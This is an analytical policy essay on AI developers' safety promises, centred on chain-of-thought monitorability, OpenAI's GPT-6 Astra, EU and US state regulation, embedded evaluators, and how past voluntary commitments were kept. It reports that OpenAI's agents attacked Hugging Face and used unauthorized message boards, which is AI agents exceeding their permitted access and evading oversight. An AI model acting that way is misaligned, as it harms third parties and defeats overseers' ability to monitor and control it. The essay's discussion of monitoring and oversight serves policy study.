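In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, asked why OpenAI had deployed a model that it knew to be better at evading accountability, only weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. He also asked what OpenAI had done to assess whether "recurrent depth" would affect oversight of its agents. As evidence, his footnotes cite posts on X by Tomek Korbak and Buck Shlegeris, who had both signed the position paper and kept discussing monitorability in public.

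Chris Van Hollen, another Democratic senator, went further the next day. According to the Chinese technology site TMTPost, he pointed out that OpenAI described Astra as one of its safest models even though its chain of thought had become less monitorable. He asked OpenAI to publish the risk standard it had used to approve the release and to reply by 17 September. He wrote that OpenAI should immediately stop offering its models to the public if it could not show that they were sufficiently monitorable. He also wanted the company to give technical information to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

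Van Hollen wanted a much stricter rule than any proposed in the position paper, but he had no power to impose it. An individual senator can't make a company answer a letter or withdraw a product. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, had more leverage, and that week he opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* quotes OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans responding to both senators. Evans said that OpenAI had investigated the attack, published a detailed report and was strengthening its security and alignment practices, but this did not address Van Hollen's demand about monitorability.

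OpenAI gave members of the House of Representatives some of what they asked for. It told two of them that it was building automated shutdown capabilities but did not give them the logs of the July attack. One of the two, Greg Casar, called the response "insufficient" in a letter to Altman (Casar, 2026). *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to continue its pause on models until independent oversight existed.

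Public statements can make it harder for a developer to back away from them. If OpenAI had never talked about readable reasoning or measured it, the senators would have had much less to complain about. But the company released Astra knowing what the system card would reveal, which is why Davies and Bearman doubt that reputational pressure is enough by itself. Criticism from researchers and legislators matters less to a company if its customers are happy.

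The pressure was also misdirected. OpenAI attracted criticism because it had published detailed bad results, and a developer with an equally opaque model and a vaguer system card would have attracted less. Because OpenAI's promise to report is conditional, it could respond to such criticism by reporting less. Reputation restrains developers better when disclosure is mandatory, which requires a law.

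### What Europe requires

EU rules come closest to legally requiring developers to report monitorability. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those large enough to affect society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the Act.

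Signatories have to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they put it on the market. Measure 7.5 of the safety chapter covers changes in the wider risk landscape. These include information about how well safeguards work, for example that a model's chain of thought has become less legible to humans, and new architectures that make models substantially more efficient or capable. Constantin was probably referring to this report.

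This goes further than the position paper in one respect. Korbak and colleagues made reporting depend on credible tests, whereas developers can provide the description the code calls for without any agreed test. If Astra's design counts as novel under the code, the AI Office may also have learned more about it than OpenAI's critics have. But the code sets no minimum score and doesn't forbid less readable designs. Signatories publish at most summaries of their reports, so the reports do little to help outsiders judge whether a company has kept its word.

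The Commission can do far more than a senator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market (The Next Web, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). It can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

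These penalties apply to breaches of the Act, and a poor monitorability score is not automatically a breach. The Commission would have to argue that the developer had failed to manage a systemic risk or had withheld information it was required to provide. A developer that candidly reported a decline in monitorability and explained why its other safeguards were adequate would have a reasonable defence. The threat of recall is therefore much more useful for keeping developers honest with the regulator than for keeping models' reasoning readable.

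### California and New York

In California, a developer's promise can become a legal obligation. SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. These risks include an incident in which a developer's model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. If a developer doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

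The best-known promises about monitorability are not in frameworks under SB 53. OpenAI's commitment on training is in a post about a new model, its promise to report is on its alignment blog, and its limit on lost monitorability is in a system card. If OpenAI copied the limit into its framework and attached a number to it, California could penalize the company for exceeding it, at least where catastrophic risk was at stake. The present wording gives no number, so if OpenAI copied it unchanged, the attorney general would have great difficulty proving a breach.

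A developer can also change its framework without anyone's permission, though it has to publish a material change within 30 days and give its reasons. Disclosure lets outsiders see what the developer removed, which is better than a promise that quietly lapses, but it doesn't stop the developer from removing a limit that its next model is about to exceed.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. This prohibition extends beyond the framework and could apply to a blog post or an interview, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic wrongly believed that it had removed almost every leak of reasoning into its training rewards, and a statement based on that belief might well qualify for the exemption. The exemption would not protect a company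 whose managers knew of a leak and denied it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, resembles California's law. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. Neither state lets members of the public sue a developer for breaking its own framework, so enforcement depends on whether the attorney general decides to act. The fines are also small for a company that may spend far more on training one model.

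Making frameworks enforceable may discourage companies from putting firm promises in them. A company's lawyers now have a reason to leave those promises in posts and interviews, where they still earn the company credit but carry less legal risk. A critic could test a developer's sincerity by asking it to move such a promise into its framework.

### When a safety claim might be deceptive

Consumer law can apply to some promises that a framework leaves out. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices, and it doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. This test is close to the weak version of the safety-washing charge, which also doesn't depend on motive. The FTC has long applied the test to companies that broke their own privacy policies, and could plausibly apply it to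 a developer that broke a written promise about how it trains its models.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 Thinking shows how hard such a case would be. In it, OpenAI restated its commitment on training after graders had already seen some of the model's reasoning. The FTC would first have to show that the claim was false, and OpenAI could argue that the exposure had put no pressure on the reasoning. The FTC would then have to show that customers cared. A business giving an AI agent access to its servers might care a lot, but a student wanting help with an essay probably wouldn't.

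Statements of aim are safer for a company because it can miss an aim without having misled anyone. A first offence under the general ban on deception usually leads to an order about future conduct rather than a fine. The law is most useful against a specific, false claim about what a company currently does.

Investors may be better able than consumers to hold a developer to its words. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported in early November 2026 that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month. Investors can sue a company over material misstatements in its offering documents, so a safety promise is riskier for the company there than in a blog post. Companies respond to that risk by adding caveats, so a listed developer's promises may become more accurate but less impressive.

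No federal law yet requires developers to preserve or report monitorability. Blumenthal cited Astra as a reason for "mandatory independent auditing", which a bill of his would introduce. Developers would have to submit information about their products to the Department of Energy before deploying them (Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI has also called for binding rules. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asks for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", and the company wants it to include independent assessments (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026). This is hard to describe as an attempt to avoid regulation altogether, though a company may hope to influence the rules it asks for.

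### Letting outsiders in

A penalty is of little use if outsiders can't tell when a developer has broken its promise, as is the case with the promise not to train on the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman think outsiders need access to raw reasoning to check nearly everything else a developer reports. They want approved outsiders to get this reasoning unsummarized through the developer's API, along with enough detail about the architecture to judge whether the model still needs its written reasoning. They would limit access to groups such as embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, because competitors could train their own models on the reasoning and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

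The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was an early test of how useful such access is when the developer sets the terms. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They looked mainly at events between 7 and 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. Hawley complained that they could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. The researchers still published enough damaging information for Hawley to base much of his letter on it. Limited access can therefore bring damaging facts to light, but the company keeps considerable control over which ones become public.

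On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised something similar. Anthropic followed through on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains.

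METR is the only group with these rights. Anthropic has two lower tiers of outside evaluators, and those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and three other assessors followed in November and gave them less access than employees have.

Anthropic can withhold details of its models' architecture from METR, a restriction that matters particularly for readable reasoning. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work with other companies. It also reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it and after internal approval. So if Anthropic adopted recurrent depth, the evaluators might need the company's permission to learn about it. They could still notice signs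 of it, such as shorter reasoning or a sudden improvement on problems that the model solves without writing anything down.

METR's first major findings on Anthropic that autumn came from a separate project, which had begun before the embedded team arrived. METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities around twice as fast as a year earlier, while Amodei was publicly urging the industry to slow down. METR could evidently publish a conclusion that was awkward for its host, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely it could present its estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. He accepted that they make it "harder for others to check METR's work", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating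 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR is funded by donations and doesn't take payment for its work, though AI companies do give it free access to their models.

Others doubt that the team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell is probably right about a full audit, but some promises about monitorability take much less work to check. A small team with an employee's access could run Redwood Research's quick check for leaked reasoning on every new model. If it published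 the results, outsiders could verify a promise they have never been able to check, and do so more easily than for most other promises.

A company that voluntarily hosts embedded evaluators can decline to renew the arrangement. As an alternative, Davies and Bearman suggest that an Independent Verification Organization could repeat their audit of developers' disclosures with deeper access. In most versions of this idea, the government licenses private bodies to check developers against agreed standards. The licence would give inspectors authority that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. But developers would probably still pay for the inspections and choose among the inspectors, so the government would have to watch for inspectors who compete by being lenient.

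### Waiting for one's rivals

Even a developer that sincerely values readable reasoning may give it up if it expects competitors to do so. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Renan Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examined this problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published two months after the position paper. Davies and Bearman cite that work on the capability and efficiency developers could gain by moving away from written reasoning. They call this a coordination problem because each developer may hesitate to forgo those gains for the sake of monitorability without assurance that the others will do the same.

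The table illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Two developers each choose between a readable design and a more efficient but less readable one. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to developer A, and the second is its value to developer B, counting both profit and safety.

| Illustration only | B keeps its reasoning readable | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its reasoning readable** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
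| **A switches** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Both developers do best if both keep their reasoning readable, but A's best choice is whatever it expects B to do. If B keeps its reasoning readable, A gets 6 by doing the same and 5 by switching. If B switches, A gets 3 by switching too and 1 by keeping its reasoning readable. Let p be the probability A assigns to B keeping its reasoning readable. The expected value to A is 6p + 1(1 − p) if it keeps its own readable and 5p + 3(1 − p) if it switches. The first is larger only when p is above two thirds. A developer could therefore want both to keep their reasoning readable and still switch because it was only 60% confident that its rival would do so.

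In this situation, information can solve the problem. If each developer reports its architecture and monitorability results, and someone credible checks them, each can see that the other hasn't switched. This is the strongest argument for the disclosures that Davies and Bearman propose. It also supports statements such as the position paper, because a public sign that rivals care about monitorability should raise p, even if it binds nobody.

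Now suppose that switching while the rival holds back is worth 8 instead of 5, perhaps because the efficient design wins most of the market. Each developer then does better by switching, whatever the other does, so both end up with 3 when they could have had 6. Assurance no longer helps, because a developer that is sure its rival will hold back still gains by switching. Only a penalty worth more than 2 would change either developer's choice. Which version is closer to reality depends on how much capability or money the less readable designs bring, and outsiders don't know that for the largest models.

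Governments could impose such a penalty, or developers could agree on one. In their essay on reasoning transparency, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind suggest that developers' commitments, or possibly regulation, could preserve transparent architectures. Davies and Bearman summarize the proposal as requiring a developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that its model has not become harder to monitor. An agreement among companies might raise questions under competition law, because competitors would be agreeing not to use a more efficient technology. A legal requirement would avoid that problem.

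Real agreements would also have to include more than two developers. Davies and Bearman limit their argument about coordination to American companies, and a Chinese developer that switched could undermine an agreement even if every American company kept it. The European rules have an advantage here because they apply to any developer that offers a sufficiently capable model in the EU, wherever it is based. But the rules in Europe, California and New York mostly penalize a developer for hiding information, making false claims or ignoring its own framework. They can help give a hesitant developer the assurance it needs in the first version of the game, but in the second, a developer could report accurately that it had switched, promise nothing in its framework and keep the whole gain from switching.

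## How earlier voluntary AI commitments were kept

AI companies have been making voluntary safety promises since 2023, so there is some evidence of what they do when a promise becomes inconvenient or a rival ignores it. They have mostly published what they promised to, though sometimes late. They have done much worse on promises to spend money or stop work, but outsiders also find those promises hardest to check.

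### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study harms to society, and use AI to help with problems such as climate change. The companies said they would keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. The text contained no deadlines, and the White House set up no way to check compliance.

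*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed 16 companies with 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage from the commitments. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

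The average company satisfied 53% of the questions. OpenAI did best with 25 of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23, while Apple satisfied only four. A "no" means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. This matters most for the protection of model weights, where companies scored lowest, because a company has good reason not to describe its defences to thieves. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text scores at zero and the table at 100%.)

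All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives. Only five published safety evaluations. Half the companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, although such rewards are fairly cheap and work only if people know about them. Only Google and Inflection AI showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources.

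The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half the companies made no such models and many of those passed automatically. Among the eight that did make them, the average was still 84%. The scoring was also generous where a commitment was vaguely worded. For example, Meta got credit for "protecting children" because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

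Some companies gave themselves more credit than the researchers did. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models, which another commitment already required. Salesforce cited a programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

These scores don't measure whether the promises changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's practices were already closer to the commitments. They recommend that companies report what they did to fulfil each promise, partly so that outsiders can judge whether the companies would have done it anyway. Critics who call developers' statements on monitorability safety-washing face the same difficulty if they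 claim that the statements changed nothing.

### A deadline in Paris

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, did include a deadline. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The UK government said in its announcement that, in the extreme, companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

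According to METR's 2025 list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of the 16 published a framework, counting a draft from xAI. Several of the frameworks appeared in the last days before the summit. Of the other six, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, and Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates had published nothing that METR counted.

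The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard nine days after the deadline. It judged that ten of the 16 companies had failed to fulfil every component of the commitment, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. It gave six companies an F and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-minus.

Some of the companies that missed the deadline had a partial excuse, because the commitments cover only "frontier" models and not every signatory was building one. Inflection AI had lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit. But its co-founder Reid Hoffman welcomed the agreement, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes him as looking forward to "discussing our safety framework" in France. Inflection got publicity for signing in May 2024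 but never appeared on METR's list of companies that had published a framework.

Four more companies joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework, including all three from China. One of the three, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared the following July. No signatory seems to have faced a formal penalty for missing the deadline.

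Even so, the deadline probably helped. More than half of the companies' frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Legislators in Europe and California were moving towards making such frameworks compulsory, which gave companies another reason to write one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. It found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. An outside reviewer with access to the company could find out more. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

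### Access and reports that came late

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's institute this access by late April 2024. Compliance later improved, at least at OpenAI, which included the institute's findings in the system card it published with GPT-6 Astra. The agreement set no deadline, so judging compliance after six months would have been too harsh.

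The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was also about timing. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to report publicly on the capabilities, limitations and safety testing of significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the short document that normally contains this information. The card appeared about three weeks later, and critics complained that it said little about safety. Google published a fuller version at the end of April.

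Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. By that standard the card was early, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did not leave preview until June. But the public was already using the model and was exposed to any risks it posed, whether or not Google called it experimental.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The signatories were right that a safety report is most useful before people start using a model, but the Seoul text doesn't clearly support their accusation. Companies agreed to "provide public transparency" on how they implement the commitments, but they may withhold sensitive commercial information and don't have to publish a report on the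 day of release. The 2023 promise is a better basis for the complaint, although it set no deadline for reports either.

Google had generally reported on its models before this. Wang and colleagues had credited it with meeting six of the seven public reporting criteria they checked, so the Gemini case looks like a lapse in a promise that Google mostly kept. Anyone could see the lapse because the release and the model card both had public dates.

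### Twenty percent of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later it disbanded the team, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. About six people familiar with its work told him that the team had to rely on the company's ordinary quarterly budgets and that senior managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips between budgets. Tech Brew, citing a later New Yorker investigation, put the team's actual share of computing power at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

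These sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports their account. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman came closest to an explanation when they answered Leike's criticism by describing an approach to safety that put more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. That might be a good reason to change research priorities, but it doesn't explain why a team that still existed couldn't get the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised it.

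The 20% promise was less precise than it sounded. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% of the computing power every year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year, in which case OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the promise.

The promise has also become easier to keep, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company now has far more. OpenAI may since have used that much on research it would describe as superalignment, but outsiders can't tell because the company never said publicly what would count. The team could not wait for the company to grow, though, and the evidence is strong that OpenAI did not give it the resources the announcement had led people to expect.

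### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It promised to pause training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, until it had the safeguards the policy required for them. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this with a weaker promise to delay only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

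Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This could be true, since a company that expects its rivals to continue may achieve little by stopping alone. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and its promise to pause was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold even when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic withdrew the promise as competition intensified and before it had had to halt a major training run under it.

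Anthropic acted on the pledge while it was in force. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards its policy required for models that might substantially help someone make a biological weapon, although it had not established that the model was that capable. These safeguards cost money and sometimes blocked legitimate users. Anthropic applied them imperfectly, and later disclosed that contractors' conversations had gone unfiltered.

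OpenAI had made its safeguards conditional on competitors ten months before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities, to say that it might adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Rodriguez paraphrases the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out OpenAI's conditions. Before making such a change, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to them, and announce it. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

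OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. The requirement to announce an adjustment is useful because a secret adjustment would be a clear breach. But OpenAI itself decides whether the other conditions are met, and a company under commercial pressure is poorly placed to judge whether weaker safeguards would be harmless.

There is also evidence from the same framework that companies sometimes keep expensive promises. The framework requires safeguards during development, not only at release, for models with the most dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level of hacking capability, it delayed its largest planned training run while it tightened security. Rodriguez, who is otherwise critical of the company, calls this expensive and admirable. However, the delay came only weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the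 company might have paused even without a framework.

In the Seoul text, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model that poses intolerable risks, with no exception for competition. However, their approaches to all eight of the detailed commitments "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly. Anthropic could therefore argue that it followed the agreement by publishing version 3.0 and its reasons. The Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Gallagher gives a structural explanation in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Competition puts any company that pauses at a disadvantage, and each company alone decides whether its own rules require a pause.

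### How companies revise their promises

When a company weakens a promise openly, the public can at least adjust its expectations. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined how often companies are open about such changes. The study collected every retrievable public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks, traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions, and compared the changes with whatever each company had published about them, such as a changelog or an announcement.

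Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the significant changes, the company did not say in its account that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. By this standard, companies failed to disclose 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. If mentioning the general subject counts as disclosure, the overall figure falls from 64% to 30%.

These figures are less certain than they look. A language model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and no human coded the material independently of Zhu. Under the coding rules, a commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weaker, which raises the share of weakenings. However, when Zhu reviewed the doubtful cases, most of the corrections to disclosure codes favoured the companies, changing "silent" to "partly announced".

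Anthropic did fairly well on disclosure in this comparison. For each revision since version 2.2, including the one that removed the pause pledge, it has published a marked-up copy showing every change in wording. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Anthropic's most controversial retreat was therefore one of the best documented, and a company that changed its framework quietly might have attracted less criticism.

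California's law requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks but not to list those changes. Zhu argues that this is the wrong requirement, because a reader who knows why a company revised its framework may still not know which promises it dropped.

### The accord of September 2026

The newest voluntary commitment is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

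All six companies had also accepted the Seoul commitments, and all but xAI had signed the 2023 White House commitments. The five that signed the White House commitments received scores on them ranging from 50% for Nvidia to 83% for OpenAI. This record is a poor basis for predicting how the companies will treat the new accord, which is too recent to have a record of its own. Outsiders should soon see whether each company has appointed an auditor, but they may never learn whether the auditor changed a decision unless the company or the auditor publishes it.

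### Which kinds of promise companies kept

The table scores each promise on four features. A promise is specific if informed readers would agree on what would break it, and checkable if outsiders can tell from public information whether the company has kept it. It is costly if keeping it would take substantial money or delay a valuable model. It is dated if it sets a deadline or names an event by which the company must act. The scores are judgements, and "partly" covers a wide range.

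| Promise or request | Specific | Checkable | Costly | Dated | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023: report what models can do | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | All 16 companies did |
| The same promise, applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Google reported about three weeks after release |
| White House, 2023: protect model weights | Partly | No | Yes | No | Public evidence for only five or six of 16 companies |
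| Bletchley, 2023: give governments access before release | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Three of four companies had not done so after almost six months; at least some complied later |
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of computing power for superalignment | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | The team never received it, according to insiders |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards are not ready | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Anthropic openly removed the pledge in 2026 |
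| Seoul, 2024: publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Ten of 16 companies did, one of them as a draft |
| Seoul, 2024: stop if risks are intolerable | Partly | No | Yes | No | Several companies weakened their own versions |
| OpenAI, 2025: require safeguards, with an exception for rivals' conduct | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No known use of the exception; OpenAI held up a large training run in 2026 |
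| White House accord, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | None reported | No record yet |
| OpenAI, 2026: report monitorability and controllability | Yes | Yes | Little at first | Yes, with each system card | Kept for GPT-6 Astra, despite bad results |
| OpenAI, 2026: put no direct pressure on the chain of thought | Yes | No | Partly | No | Graders saw some reasoning by accident; OpenAI later used weaker wording |
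| OpenAI, 2026: accept no loss of monitoring beyond a certain level | No | No | Yes | No | OpenAI has not named the level |
| Position paper, 2025: weigh monitorability in decisions | No | No | Only if the score changes the decision | No | A request, so no company could break it |

Companies mostly kept promises that were easy to keep and easy to check. Deadlines also seem to help, since several companies published their Seoul frameworks just before the deadline. But six of the 16 companies missed it, and half of the White House signatories showed no evidence of rewarding people who report flaws in AI systems, which would have been easy to do and easy to check.

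Companies had a worse record on costly promises, but it is hard to say whether the cost was the reason. Most of these promises were also hard to check, so a company could neglect them without much risk of exposure. No promise in the table was specific, checkable, costly and tied to a date. Developers have hardly ever made such a promise, so nobody knows how they would treat one.

The way researchers collect the evidence also makes checkability seem more valuable than it is. Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero when they found no public evidence, so some of the companies that scored zero on protecting model weights may have excellent security. A promise may also seem to have been kept only because it was easy to document.

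The cases are also too few and too closely related to support firm conclusions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for most of them, so the table partly reflects the habits of three companies. Journalists wrote about the superalignment team and the Gemini card because something had gone wrong, and they would have had little reason to write about commitments that were kept. It is reasonable to expect the next promise to follow the same pattern, but one or two well-documented exceptions could overturn it.

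### Reporting monitorability and acting on it

OpenAI's promise to report on monitorability takes little effort to keep and can be checked, and companies usually keep promises like that. Still, OpenAI has done better than these precedents suggest. Only five of the 16 White House signatories had published safety evaluations by the end of 2024, and Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. OpenAI published Astra's poor monitorability results on the day it began releasing the model.

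OpenAI's commitment not to put direct pressure on the chain of thought is more like its promise about superalignment. Both concern what happens inside the company, where outsiders can't see whether it is keeping its word. But OpenAI searched its training for violations of the chain-of-thought commitment and published what it found, whereas the public learned from unhappy insiders that the company hadn't provided the computing power it promised for superalignment.

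If OpenAI's later, softer wording of that commitment had appeared in a safety framework, it would count under Zhu's rules as a weakening that the company had not accounted for. But the study covers only frameworks, and OpenAI made both statements in posts. Statements about monitorability can therefore weaken without being recorded in even the most thorough existing survey of such changes.

The request to weigh monitorability in decisions about training and release has almost none of the features associated with compliance. It most resembles the White House promise to empower trust and safety teams, for which only two of 16 companies could show adequate evidence. The comparable promises to pause suggest that developers will usually find reasons to go ahead when weighing monitorability would mean giving up a valuable model. OpenAI's release of Astra fits this expectation, but one release can't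 confirm it.

This last comparison is also unfair because the companies themselves made the commitments to the White House and in Seoul, whereas researchers wrote the position paper in their own names and promised nothing on any company's behalf. The record of broken promises therefore counts against trusting what OpenAI has promised about monitorability, but it is weak evidence about whether the researchers were sincere.

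The early history of safety frameworks is a closer parallel to the paper. They began in 2023 as a voluntary practice that a few researchers recommended and a few companies adopted. Sixteen companies then promised to publish them, and by 2026 the EU and California had written them into law. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, predicted in Seoul that the commitments would help to "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". So voluntary advice can become law. But no law required a framework to contain a promise to pause, and Anthropic dropped its promise within two months of California's law taking effect.
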